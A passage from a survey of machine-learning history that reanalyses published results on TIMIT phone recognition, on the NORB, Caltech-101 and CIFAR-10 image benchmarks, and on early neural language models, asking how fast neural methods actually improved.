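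Adding a second layer cut the error significantly, but from the fourth layer on, the error stayed between 23% and 24%. Making the layers wider hardly mattered, as networks with 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 units per layer all had errors between 23.3% and 23.6%. For a similar system, Mohamed, Yu and Deng report an error of 26.1% with one hidden layer and 22.9% with four. A large pretrained network with one hidden layer was therefore no better than Robinson's recurrent network of the early 1990s.

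Another Toronto recogniser from the same period also shows that restricted Boltzmann machines were not enough by themselves. Mohamed and Hinton reported an error of 26.7% for it, slightly worse than Robinson's. Lopes and Perdigão list its accuracy as 77.3%, an error of 22.7%. This is probably a misprint for 73.3%, because they also write that it beat a conventional system by 0.6 points, and the conventional system in the Toronto group's list had an error of 27.3%.

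The 23.0% is slightly optimistic because it was the lowest of several scores on the core test set. The team had a separate development set of 50 speakers for tuning. Among the networks in their tables, the one with the lowest error on the development set, 21.74%, had an error of 23.54% on the test set. Choosing by the development set would have given a result about half a percentage point worse, though still better than 24.4%.

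### What the 2009 comparison left out

Mohamed and colleagues compared their result with nine earlier ones, with error rates from 36% down to 24.4%. Robinson's 26.1% was the only one they labelled as coming from a neural network. They listed the results from highest error to lowest, without dates, which wrongly suggests steady progress over time. The 34.8% and 33% results date from 2006, eight years after the 24.4% result.

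They also left out a neural result on the same test set. Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, had trained a recurrent network that reached an error of 24.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the best published result. Its units were memory cells with gates that learn when to store, keep and release information, a design called long short-term memory. One half of the network processed the sentence forwards and the other half backwards, so it could use sounds on both sides of a phone. Its training method required only the correct string of phones, not their timing, so it did not need a Markov model. The network had 183,080 weights, about one seventy-fifth as many as the network of 2009.

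The 24.6% error rate was an average over ten training runs with a standard error of 0.20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. The best of ten such runs would typically have an error rate of around 23.6%, so the average looks worse in a list of records, although it is more informative than a best score.

A footnote in the 2009 paper mentions a more serious challenge to its account. In 2006, researchers at Brno University of Technology had reported an error of 21.48% with a hierarchy of neural networks. An early version, with an error of 24.8%, used one network to process the sound before the middle of a phone, another to process the sound after it, and a third to combine their answers. Tuning the layer sizes, adding a language model and splitting the sound into five blocks instead of two lowered the error to 21.48%. Mohamed and colleagues left this result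 out of their main comparison because the Brno team had used the complete test set and nonstandard speech units.

Robinson's network had an error 1.1 points lower on the complete set than on the core set, so the Brno system might have had an error of about 22.6% on the core set. The effect of the speech units is harder to estimate. To say "b", a speaker closes the lips, which produces a short near-silence, and then releases them. Standard scoring counts the closure as silence and the release as "b", while the Brno researchers counted both as one "b". The Toronto group later argued that the Brno results would probably have been worse with standard units. Even so, neural networks may have taken the lead three years before the deep belief network, and they may never have lost it on the complete test set. Of the results that Lopes and Perdigão list for that set, Robinson's is the best until 2006.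 The best after that are from the Brno system and a 2007 extension of it, which had an error of 21.0%.

### The effect of counting silences

In 2010 Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues in the Toronto group reported an error of 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*. They gave the network a new first layer that could represent how the numbers describing the sound vary together, followed by eight more layers, and widened the window from 11 frames to 15. To isolate the effect of the new first layer, they also compared two five-layer networks with the same preprocessing. The error was 23.7% with an ordinary first layer and 22.3% with the new one.

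The 2009 and 2010 headline figures are not comparable because in 2009 the team removed the silences at the start and end of each sentence before scoring. Most researchers counted them, as the team did for the 20.5% figure in 2010. Without them, the same network's error was 21.7%. The 192 test sentences contain 384 of these silences, which recognisers almost always get right. If the 2010 network got them all right, an error of 21.7% on the other phones would give 20.6% overall, very close to the reported 20.5%. The same calculation turns the 2009 figure of 23.0% into about 21.8%.

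The table shows the main results on the core test set. All figures except the estimate come from Dahl and colleagues' comparison and from Fernández and colleagues.

| Year | System | Neural network? | Error with end silences (%) | Error without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 (probably 1991) | Recurrent network | Yes | 26.1 | – |
| 1998 | Bayesian triphone model | No | 25.6 | – |
| 1998 | Heterogeneous classifiers | No | 24.4 | – |
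| 2007 | Hidden trajectory model | No | 24.8 | – |
| 2008 | Long short-term memory network | Yes | 24.6 | – |
| 2009 | Triphone model with Gaussian mixtures | No | 22.7 | – |
| 2009 | Deep belief network | Yes | about 21.8 (estimate) | 23.0 |
| 2010 | Deep belief network, new first layer | Yes | 20.5 | 21.7 |

IBM researchers got the Gaussian-mixture result of 2009 by applying methods from large-vocabulary recognition to TIMIT. Compared with that result, neural networks were ahead by about one point, instead of the 1.4 points that the Toronto group's first paper suggested. But the IBM system had a better language model, so the comparison probably understates the neural network's advantage.

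Neural networks kept improving on TIMIT after 2010. Deep recurrent networks with long short-term memory reached an error rate of 17.7% in 2013, and a convolutional network reached 16.7% in 2014. Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka lowered it to about 14.7% in *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018).

### Did the neural curve bend?

When end silences are counted in every year, the neural error rate fell by about 4.3 points up to 2009, an average of 0.24 points a year if the period starts in 1991. It then fell by 1.3 points in 2010, roughly five times as fast. The published figures show a twelvefold acceleration, from 0.2 points a year over the 15 years to 2009 (3.1 points in total) to 2.5 points in a single year, but much of that comes from counting end silences in some years and not others.

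A fivefold acceleration is still hard to reconcile with a smooth curve, and later results make it harder. The error fell by another 3.8 points from 2010 to 2014, or almost one point a year. A straight line from 26.1% in 1994 to 16.7% in 2014 would pass through 19.5% in 2008, when the best neural result on the core set was 24.6%. That five-point gap is around ten times the sampling error. A curve that falls by a constant percentage each year misses by slightly more. On TIMIT, then, neural network progress seems to have sped up abruptly, before the headline results of 2011 and 2012.

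Whether the deep belief network was a sudden advance or the next step in a slow trend depends largely on the Brno system, a single result with non-standard speech units. Without it, the neural error fell by 1.5 points between 1991 and 2008 and then by 2.8 points in 2009. With it, at a rough core-set estimate of 22.6%, the error fell by about 0.23 points a year from 1991 to 2006 and 0.27 points a year from 2006 to 2009, a nearly constant rate that rises only in 2010.

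There are few data points because few laboratories were working on the problem. The neural results in the table come from Cambridge, from Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland and Munich, and from Toronto, with none between 1994 and 2008. Other groups published neural results in those years, but under different conditions. One network in 2003 had an error of 24.2% on the part of the test set outside the core, and Pinto, Yegnanarayana and colleagues (2007) reported 26.6% with silence excluded. It is unclear how either would have scored on the core set with standard scoring.

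Progress may also have been slow because of a lack of effort more than a lack of good methods. The best conventional error rate on the core set also stayed the same for 11 years, then fell by 1.7 points when IBM applied its existing tools. If a few months of attention could do that for Gaussian mixtures, a larger group of neural network researchers might have made some of the gains of 2009 and 2010 years earlier. The big networks of 2009 and 2010 depended on graphics processors, but the 2008 recurrent network was far smaller and nearly as good as anything else at the time.

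In their 2011 survey, Lopes and Perdigão concluded from a graph of results that an accuracy of about 80% would be "hard to beat". Neural networks passed 82% within two years. Progress seemed to have almost stopped because the graph mixed results from the complete and core test sets. Its best result for 2007 was the extended Brno system's 79.0% on the complete set, and its best for 2011 was a deep belief network's 79.3% on the core set. On the core set alone, the best accuracy in the survey's list rose by about four points over those years.

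## Object recognition on NORB, Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10, 2004 to 2012

Naming the object in a picture is harder than reading a digit, and three public datasets from the 2000s tested this ability in very different ways. Neural networks did well on NORB and CIFAR-10 in those years but trailed on Caltech-101.

NORB contains pictures of 50 toys, ten each of animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. LeCun, Huang and Bottou describe how they made the pictures in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (2004). They painted every toy the same bright green, put it on a turntable and photographed it with two cameras set about as far apart as human eyes, from 36 directions and 9 heights under 6 kinds of lighting. Programs received the pictures in greyscale, at 96 by 96 pixels, so that they could tell the categories apart only by shape. The standard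 version shows each toy in the middle of a plain background and has 24,300 pairs of pictures for training and 24,300 for testing. The training and test sets each use a different half of the toys.

Caltech-101 has about 9,000 photographs from the web of objects in 101 categories, such as beavers, chairs and metronomes. Researchers usually train on 15 or 30 photographs from each category and test on the rest. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky put together at Toronto in 2009, has 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. Each category has 5,000 photographs for training and 1,000 for testing, but they are only 32 pixels square.

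### Visual words and sparse coding

The usual alternative to neural networks on photographs started from SIFT, the hand-designed summary of the edge directions in a patch. In a version that Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce published in 2006, the program sorts the SIFT descriptors from many training photographs into a few hundred clusters, called visual words. For a new photograph, it computes descriptors all over the picture and replaces each with the nearest word. It then counts how often each word occurs in the whole picture, in each quarter and in each sixteenth, which gives 21 sets of counts. These form a spatial pyramid, which records roughly where things are but hardly changes when they shift slightly. A support vector machine compares photographs by how much their counts overlap.

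Replacing a descriptor with its nearest word throws away a lot of information. From 2009 the best systems of this type used sparse coding instead, which describes each descriptor x as a weighted mixture of a few words. If the words are the columns of a matrix D, the program looks for the weights z that minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the mixture reproduces the descriptor. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

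Despite the rivalry, these systems resembled convolutional networks. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) point out in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* that SIFT is a bank of edge filters followed by pooling, which merges the responses from neighbouring positions, and that counting visual words amounts to another layer of the same kind. People designed only the bottom layer. The program learned the visual words from data, but without labels or an error signal passed back to adjust them.

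### NORB

On the standard version of NORB, LeCun and colleagues achieved an error rate of 6.6% with a convolutional network of about 90,000 weights. The error rate was 12.6% for their best support vector machine, 16.6% for a lookup of the most similar training example, and 30.2% for a linear classifier.

The support vector machine had still not converged after several days on the full-size pairs, so the team gave it single pictures shrunk to 32 pixels square, which put it at a disadvantage. When they instead condensed each full-size pair into 95 numbers, its error was 13.3%, which is some evidence that the missing second picture was not the main problem. A larger limitation is that none of the competing classifiers used SIFT or similar hand-engineered features. The experiment shows that a convolutional network could beat general-purpose classifiers on raw or compressed pixels, but not how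 classifiers using such features would have done.

The table gives later results, mostly from lists that the record-setters published. Those lists contain no entries that use hand-engineered descriptors, so the right-hand column has none.

| Year | Neural networks, error (%) | Other methods, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.6 (convolutional network) | 12.6 (support vector machine on pixels) |
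| 2009 | 5.0 (deep belief network) | – |
| 2009 | 2.87 (convolutional network with added edge information) | – |
| 2011 | 2.53 (convolutional network with contrast filters) | 2.79 (clustered patches) |

The 2.53% comes from Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, who used graphics processors to train much larger networks than before. It is an average over 100 training runs, which ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%. Without shifted copies of the training pictures or preprocessing, the average error was 7.86%. Shifting the pictures by up to 5% lowered it to 4.71%. Preprocessing alone, with fixed filters that pick out spots brighter or darker than their surroundings, lowered it to 3.94%, and using both gave 2.53%.

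The plain network of 2011 did no better than the one of 2004, though it had 300 feature maps in its first layer and the earlier network had eight. Neural network error rates on NORB fell between those years largely because researchers added shifted copies of the training images and preprocessed the images with hand-designed filters. Cireşan and his co-authors thought NORB unusual in this respect. It has only five training toys per category, so their networks learned the training set perfectly within three to six passes and then generalised badly. The same filters had little or no effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

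Small differences in error rate on NORB are also weaker evidence than the size of the test set suggests, because the 24,300 test pairs show only 25 toys, with 972 pairs of each. Mistaking one toy car for a truck in every pair would add four percentage points to a program's error rate. The gap between 2.87% and 2.53% is about 83 pairs, less than a tenth of the pairs for one toy.

### Caltech-101

In his slides *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) wrote that supervised convolutional networks did well at object recognition "with few classes and lots of training samples". Caltech-101 had many classes and few training samples. LeCun (2009) reported in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* that an ordinary convolutional network classified only 29.0% of the Caltech-101 test photographs correctly, against 64.6% for the spatial pyramid of 2006.

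Researchers usually report accuracy rather than error on Caltech-101. The table gives the best results for 30 training photographs per category listed in *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016). It also includes an earlier network from *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (Ranzato, Huang and colleagues, 2007).

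| Year | Neural networks, accuracy (%) | SIFT-based systems, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | 64.6 (spatial pyramid) |
| 2007 | 54 | – |
| 2008 | 67.2 | – |
| 2009 | 65.6 | 73.2 (sparse coding) |
| 2010 | 66.9 | 75.7 (sparse coding) |
| 2010 or 2011 | 70.6 | – |

The date of the last neural result is uncertain. According to a note on the paper, it was written in November 2011 and posted in 2016. But the paper describes an October 2010 manuscript as "recent" and reports a CIFAR-10 score as a record, though others had beaten it by early 2011, so November 2010 seems more likely.

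In 2010 LeCun and colleagues described their accuracy of about 65% on Caltech-101 as on par with the popular SIFT model. It matched the 2006 version of that model, but sparse coding had since raised the accuracy of SIFT-based systems by about eight points, and systems that combined several kinds of descriptor scored higher still. Caltech-101 is the only one of the three datasets on which networks were compared with the strongest hand-engineered features, and the networks scored lower.

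### What made the networks better on Caltech-101

The accuracy of networks still rose from 29% to 65% with the same 30 photographs per category. In 2009 Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun found out why by testing a network with and without some of its parts.

Their network had two stages of filtering. The first applied 64 filters, each 9 pixels square, and the second combined the results into 256 maps. A simple classifier then used 4,096 numbers to choose the category. The team varied the operations that followed each filtering step:

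- Rectification replaces every filter response with its absolute value.
- Normalisation subtracts from each response a weighted average of the responses around it and then divides by their typical size, so that faint and strong patterns count about equally.
- Pooling merges the responses in a neighbourhood, either by averaging them or by keeping the largest.

The team also varied the filters, starting with either random ones or ones pretrained on unlabelled image patches, then either keeping them fixed or adjusting them with backpropagation. The table shows accuracy on Caltech-101 in per cent, as reported by LeCun and colleagues.

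| Filters | Rectified, normalised, averaged | Rectified, averaged | Normalised, largest kept | Averaged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then adjusted | 65.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 32.0 |
| Random, then adjusted | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 29.7 |
| Pretrained only | 63.7 | 46.7 | 56.0 | 9.1 |
| Random only | 62.9 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 8.8 |

The column on the right is close to a traditional convolutional network. Adding rectification and normalisation to a network that learned only from labels raised its accuracy from 29.7% to 64.7%. Pretraining then added 0.8 points, but accuracy typically varied by about one point between random choices of training photographs.

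Rectification probably matters because it stops opposite edges from cancelling when the network averages filter responses. Suppose a filter gives +1 where a picture goes from dark to light and −1 where it goes from light to dark. A bright lamp post has one edge of each kind, so the average over both is zero and the post disappears. If the network takes absolute values first, the average is 1. Keeping the largest response instead of the average also avoids this cancellation, which fits the table, where the version that did so reached 61.0% without rectification. LeCun had shown the effect in workshop slides in 2008, where replacing the usual squashing function with an absolute value raised a single-stage system from 16% to 51%.

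The bottom row surprised the researchers most. A network with random filters, in which only the final classifier was trained, scored 62.9%, within three points of the best trained version and within two of the spatial pyramid. That score depended on the network's other operations. With averaging alone, random filters scored 8.8%, and normalisation raised the rectified version from 33.7% to 62.9%.

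These results suggest that a shortage of training data does not fully explain the early failure. The network had roughly 750,000 weights and only about 3,000 training photographs. In slides from 2009, LeCun attributed the 29% to having too many weights to learn from labels alone, then added "or so we thought". A network with about as many weights and no extra data did twice as well once it had two fixed operations that took little computation. Jarrett and his co-authors later reached 69.0% without pretraining, by adding a penalty during training that kept most of the network's outputs close to zero. None of these improvements required faster computers or larger datasets. Neural network results on Caltech-101 rose steeply because researchers corrected a design flaw, which they could have done years earlier.

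### CIFAR-10

Krizhevsky's best network in 2009 had one hidden layer of 10,000 units, which he pretrained as a restricted Boltzmann machine on two million unlabelled images. Its error rate was 35.2%, compared with 62.7% for a simple classifier on the raw pixels. Adding a second layer did not improve the result.

| Year | Best neural network, error (%) | Best other method, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
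| 2009 | 35.2 | – |
| 2010 | 21.1 | 25.5 |
| 2011 | 19.5 | 20.4 |
| 2012 | about 11 | – |
| 2013 | 9.3 | – |
| 2014 | 8.8 | – |

With 10,000 test pictures, an error of 20% has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the differences between successive results are large compared with chance variation. The 2010 network was Krizhevsky's convolutional deep belief network, which he described in an unpublished manuscript. Its error is 22.4% in the list by Jarrett and colleagues and 21.1% in a later list. The 19.5% comes from the same graphics-processor study that set the NORB record. In 2012 Cireşan and colleagues cut the error to about 11% by averaging the outputs of several networks, as they did on MNIST. Each network had 300 maps in every convolutional layer. The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the survey *Object Recognition Using Deep Neural Networks* (2014), where the human error is given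 as about 6%.

Again, neither entry in the right-hand column uses SIFT. Both use features learned from patches of raw pixels, by methods that most people would not call neural networks. The 20.4% result casts doubt on what had caused the trend in the neural network results.

### Single-layer features

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, noticed that researchers kept inventing new ways to learn features but paid less attention to how many features they used or how densely they applied them. They therefore compared four simple learning methods inside one fixed system. Two were neural networks, a restricted Boltzmann machine and an autoencoder (which learns to reproduce its input), and two were clustering methods.

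The most successful method was k-means, which sorts patches into K clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. The system cuts random patches, 6 pixels square, from the training pictures. It evens out their brightness and contrast and then "whitens" them, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. After clustering, it describes any patch x by its distances z₁ to z_K from the K centres. Feature k is

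f_k(x) = max(0, μ − z_k)

where μ is the average of the distances. With three centres at distances 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 0 and 0. A patch therefore registers only with the centres that it is closer to than average. The system computes these features at all 27 × 27 positions in a picture, adds them up within each quarter and passes the totals to a linear support vector machine. With 1,600 centres, that makes 6,400 numbers per picture.

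This system had an error of 22.1% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 20.4% with 4,000 centres. A three-layer network based on the mean-covariance restricted Boltzmann machine, which also improved results on TIMIT, had an error of 29.0%. Using more features reduced the error of all four methods. Computing the features at every second position instead of every position raised the error by at least three percentage points, and at every fourth position by at least five. The team chose these settings using held-out training pictures rather than the test set.

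The restricted Boltzmann machine in this comparison had an error of 27.6%, while Krizhevsky's, which had learned from whole pictures, had an error of 35.2%. A densely applied single layer of an existing type thus beat both his network and the newer three-layer one. Much of the apparent progress in learning methods on CIFAR-10 up to 2010 may therefore have come from more features and more computation. On NORB, all four single-layer variants with 1,600 features had errors between 3.0% and 3.8%, so the choice of method made little difference.

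Depth did not look necessary in early 2011, when a single-layer system that used a clustering algorithm from the 1950s scored only 0.9 points below an eight-layer convolutional network. That gap is under two standard deviations if the two systems' mistakes were independent. A year later, convolutional networks had nearly halved their error rate.

### Labels, resolution and clutter

The best-supported reason for the different outcomes is the number of labelled pictures per category. NORB has 4,860 training pairs per category and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures, but Caltech-101 has 30. With few labels, learned filters are barely better than random ones, and learning everything from the data loses its advantage. In a comparison by Jarrett and his co-authors, a two-stage network with random filters had an error of 52.5% on CIFAR-10, and adjusting the filters with backpropagation cut it to 29.5%.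 The same step gained less than two points in the 2009 experiment on Caltech-101.

Coates and colleagues saw a similar effect on STL-10, a dataset much like CIFAR-10 but with only 100 labelled pictures per category. They shrank the pictures to CIFAR-10's size, 32 by 32 pixels, and ran the same system with 1,600 centres. The error was 48.5%, more than double the 22.1% on CIFAR-10.

Low resolution also helped neural networks, mainly by putting hand-designed features at a disadvantage. In the comparisons that LeCun presented in 2009, SIFT summarised patches 16 pixels wide. A Caltech-101 photograph had room for a grid of 34 × 34 patches, but a 32-pixel picture had room for only 5 × 5, each covering a quarter of the image. Networks also took less computation to train on small pictures. This may be why CIFAR-10 attracted researchers who worked on learning features, while those who designed features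 by hand stayed with larger photographs.

Clutter made recognition harder for the networks, at least when they had images from only one camera. LeCun, Huang and Bottou made a harder version of NORB with textured backgrounds, random shifts and a second toy at the edge of the picture. It had 291,600 training pairs, too many to train the support vector machine on. The convolutional network's error rate was 16.7% with both cameras, which helped it find the toy's outline, and 39.9% with one. Ordinary photographs come from one camera, so the 6.6% error on plain backgrounds was a poor guide to how well networks would do on them.

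### More than one neural curve

Neural error fell by about 13% a year on NORB from 2004 to 2011 and by about 32% a year on CIFAR-10 from 2009 to 2012, but hardly changed on Caltech-101 from 2008 to 2010. The rates differed partly because CIFAR-10 was new, and early gains on a new benchmark tend to be easy. The gains also had different causes: shifted copies and contrast filters on NORB, rectification on Caltech-101, and more features and larger networks on CIFAR-10. Neural progress in object recognition therefore had no single rate that one could extend to 2012. An observer in 2010 could have predicted from CIFAR-10 that networks would soon win on photographs, or the opposite from Caltech-101. ImageNet's contest had about 1,200 labelled pictures per category, much closer to CIFAR-10's number, but its photographs were large and cluttered, like those on which networks had struggled.

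Later results on Caltech-101 support the emphasis on labels. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University trained a large convolutional network, similar to the 2012 ImageNet winner, from scratch on 30 Caltech-101 photographs per category. It got 46.5% right, far less than the small network of 2009, so on Caltech-101 alone the design would have looked like a step backwards. They then trained the same design on ImageNet, kept its filters and trained only a new final classifier on the Caltech-101 photographs. This version got 86.5% right, about 11 points more than the best SIFT-based result in the table.

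## Early neural language models and their measured gains

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the words so far. After "the captain steered the", a good model makes "ship" far more likely than "sheep", which helps a speech recogniser choose between them when the sound is unclear. A shortage of labelled examples had limited neural networks' results on Caltech-101. Language models don't have this problem because the next word in any text is always the right answer, but researchers lacked the computing time to train them.

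### Counting word sequences

For decades most language models were n-gram models, which count sequences of n words. If "walking in" occurs 50 times in the training text and "the" follows it 30 times, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, gives "the" a probability of 30/50, or 0.6. Most possible three-word sequences never occur even in a long training text, but many of them will turn up in new text, so a model that gave them all a probability of zero would be useless.

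Smoothing deals with this by mixing in the counts of shorter sequences. To have something to compare their neural network with, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, used the formula

P(w | u, v) = α₀/|V| + α₁p₁(w) + α₂p₂(w | v) + α₃p₃(w | u, v)

Here u and v are the previous two words and |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary. The values p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the frequencies of w in the training text overall, after v, and after the pair u, v. The weights α add up to 1 and depend on how common the pair is. Most of the weight goes to p₃ when the pair is common, and more goes to the shorter sequences when it is rare.

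The strongest n-gram models mostly used Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a little from every count and redistributes the total among words according to how many different words each one follows. "Francisco", for example, may be common in a newspaper, but it follows almost nothing except "San", so it gets a small share.

### Perplexity

Researchers score language models on new text by perplexity, the geometric average of 1/P over all the words:

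perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P_T)^(1/T)

P₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first word, and so on up to the last word, T. If a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given the third word a probability of only 1/128, that one bad prediction would have doubled the perplexity to 8.

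A perplexity score means little unless the text and vocabulary are known. Similar smoothed trigram models scored 348 on a mixed collection of English prose and 54.1 on French-language debates from the Canadian parliament, which are much more repetitive. Researchers also replaced rare words with a single symbol, which makes prediction easier. Even percentage reductions in perplexity can mislead. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) point out in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* that a 20% reduction from 100 cuts entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) by 4.8%, while the same reduction from 500 cuts it by only 3.6%.

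### The neural probabilistic language model

N-gram models treat words as unrelated symbols. Training one on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" does not make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, although the two sentences have similar words and nearly the same structure. Bengio's group at the University of Montreal set out to fix this. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, described a first version in 2000, and a longer paper with the same title followed in 2003.

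The model keeps a table with one row of numbers, or word vector, for each word in the vocabulary. The vectors usually start out random and contain between 30 and 100 numbers. To predict the next word, the network looks up the vectors of the previous few words, typically four or five, and joins them end to end into one long vector x. It then computes

a = tanh(d + Hx)

y = b + Ua

The first line is a hidden layer, in which H holds the weights, d is a set of constants and tanh squashes each total into a number between −1 and 1. The second line gives every word in the vocabulary a score. (Some versions also connected x directly to the scores.) Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

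P(w) = e^(y_w) / Σᵢ e^(yᵢ)

For a three-word vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors along with the other weights. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", tend to get similar vectors. Since similar inputs produce similar outputs, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

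The 2000 paper tested which parts of the design mattered, using the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English books and articles. A network with fixed word vectors, derived from counts of which words occur in which contexts, had a perplexity of 345.8, hardly better than the trigram's 348. Adjusting the vectors by backpropagation reduced it to 265. In a slightly different version of the network, more context helped a little, lowering perplexity from 302 with one previous word to 281 with five and 279 with eight. The value of the hidden layer is less clear, because removing it raised perplexity by 10 points in the 2000 paper but by 42 in the 2003 paper, which used longer word vectors.

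### Results on Brown and AP News

The 2003 paper compared the network with stronger n-gram models than the 2000 paper had. On the Brown corpus, the best n-gram model, which sorted words into 500 classes, had a perplexity of 312. The network that did best on the validation text had a perplexity of 276 by itself and 252 when averaged with a smoothed trigram model. Bengio and colleagues report a difference of about 24%, because 312 is 24% more than 252. Measured as a reduction from 312, the gain is 19% for the averaged model and 12% for the network alone.

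Their second test used 14 million words of Associated Press news from 1995 and 1996. The averaged model scored 109 and the best n-gram model 117, a reduction of 7%. They published no score for the network alone. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors and made only five passes through the text. The network showed no sign of overfitting, so longer training would probably have helped. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* later found that a scaled-up version on modern hardware performs much better than expected.

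Averaging the predictions of neural and n-gram models helped because the two tended to give low probabilities to different words. Suppose an n-gram model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001, because the first completes a common phrase and the second is in a combination missing from the training text. A neural network gives them 0.04 and 0.01. Both models have a perplexity of 50 on these words. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.22 and 0.0055, which lowers the perplexity to about 29. A model can therefore improve the combination a lot even if it is no better than the other model, or somewhat worse.

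### Speech recognition in Paris

Holger Schwenk and Jean-Luc Gauvain, at the French laboratory LIMSI, put Bengio's design into working speech recognisers. They reported preliminary gains on telephone conversations in *Connectionist language modeling for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition* (2002). In *Using continuous space language models for conversational speech recognition* (2003), they reported that the word error rate fell by more than 0.4 points.

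Their most demanding test was a recogniser for French broadcast news, described in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora* (Schwenk and Gauvain, 2005). The recogniser first used an n-gram model to narrow each recording to a set of plausible word sequences. The neural network then recalculated the probabilities of only those sequences.

The n-gram model had a perplexity of 70.2 after training on about 600 million words, mostly from newspapers. Schwenk and Gauvain estimated that training their neural network on the newspaper text just once would take more than 12 days. For each pass, they therefore used a new random sample of 1% of the newspaper text and 10% of a collection of commercial transcripts, plus the 4 million words of broadcast transcripts that best matched the task. The network predicted only the 8,192 most common words out of 65,301, and the n-gram model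 predicted the rest.

The network alone had a perplexity of 80.0, worse than the n-gram model's. Averaging the two models lowered the perplexity to 66.5 and the word error rate from 14.24% to 13.75%. Using three networks lowered the error rate further, to 13.61%. In a slower, more accurate recogniser, a neural network reduced the error rate from 10.74% to 10.20%. These gains are small, but the n-gram model was carefully tuned and was trained on far more text. When both models were trained on only the 4 million words of broadcast transcripts, the network had a slightly lower perplexity, 103.0 against 107.4.

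### The cost of a large vocabulary

Training was slow because the softmax output layer had to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary to raise the probability of one word. In the Associated Press experiment, this layer took up 99.7% of the arithmetic, even after Bengio's group had cut the vocabulary from 148,721 words to 17,964.

In 2005 Frederic Morin and Bengio replaced the single choice among thousands of words with a series of choices between two branches of a tree. Each word sits at the end of a branch, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the turns that lead to it. For example, if those turns have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's probability is 0.36. In a balanced tree of 17,964 words, reaching a word takes about 14 turns. The method was over 100 times faster than the original network but considerably less accurate. Morin and Bengio based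 their tree on WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings.

Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto worked on both accuracy and speed. Their 2007 paper, *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, introduced a simpler "log-bilinear" model without the usual squashing function. It multiplies the vectors of the previous words by learned weights, adds the results to get a predicted vector, and gives high probabilities to words whose vectors match it. After training on 10 million words of Associated Press text, the model had a perplexity of 124.7, worse than the best n-gram model's 116.2. Averaging the two models' predictions reduced perplexity to 96.5.

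A year later Mnih and Hinton, in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, combined this model with a word tree that they built without WordNet. They first trained the model on a random tree, then used what it had learned about each word to repeatedly split the vocabulary into two groups. With vectors of 100 numbers, the model had a perplexity of 131.3 with the new tree and 151.2 with the random one. They also let ambiguous words appear in more than one place in the tree. Their best tree models outperformed both the slower neural networks and the best n-gram models, so the gain in speed no longer reduced accuracy.

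In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network to give real stretches of text higher scores than copies in which a random word replaced the middle one. This avoided the softmax, but the network did not output probabilities, so it has no perplexity to compare with those of the other models. They then shared the resulting word vectors among networks for several other tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and finding names.

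### The recurrent language model

All these networks predicted the next word from a fixed number of previous ones. In 2010 Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, removed that limit. Their network takes in one word at a time and updates a hidden layer s:

s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t−1))

Here w(t) is the current word, U and W are weights, and f is the same squashing function used in 1980s networks. A softmax turns s(t) into probabilities for the next word. Because s(t) depends partly on s(t−1), which depends on s(t−2), information can in principle persist for any number of words.

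At first the training method adjusted the weights using only the current step, so it was partly luck whether the network learned to keep useful information. In *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011) passed the error back through several earlier steps and found that four or five were enough. They also sorted the vocabulary into classes, so the network first predicted a class and then a word within it. This cut a training pass from 154 minutes to about 10, but perplexity rose from 123 to about 135.

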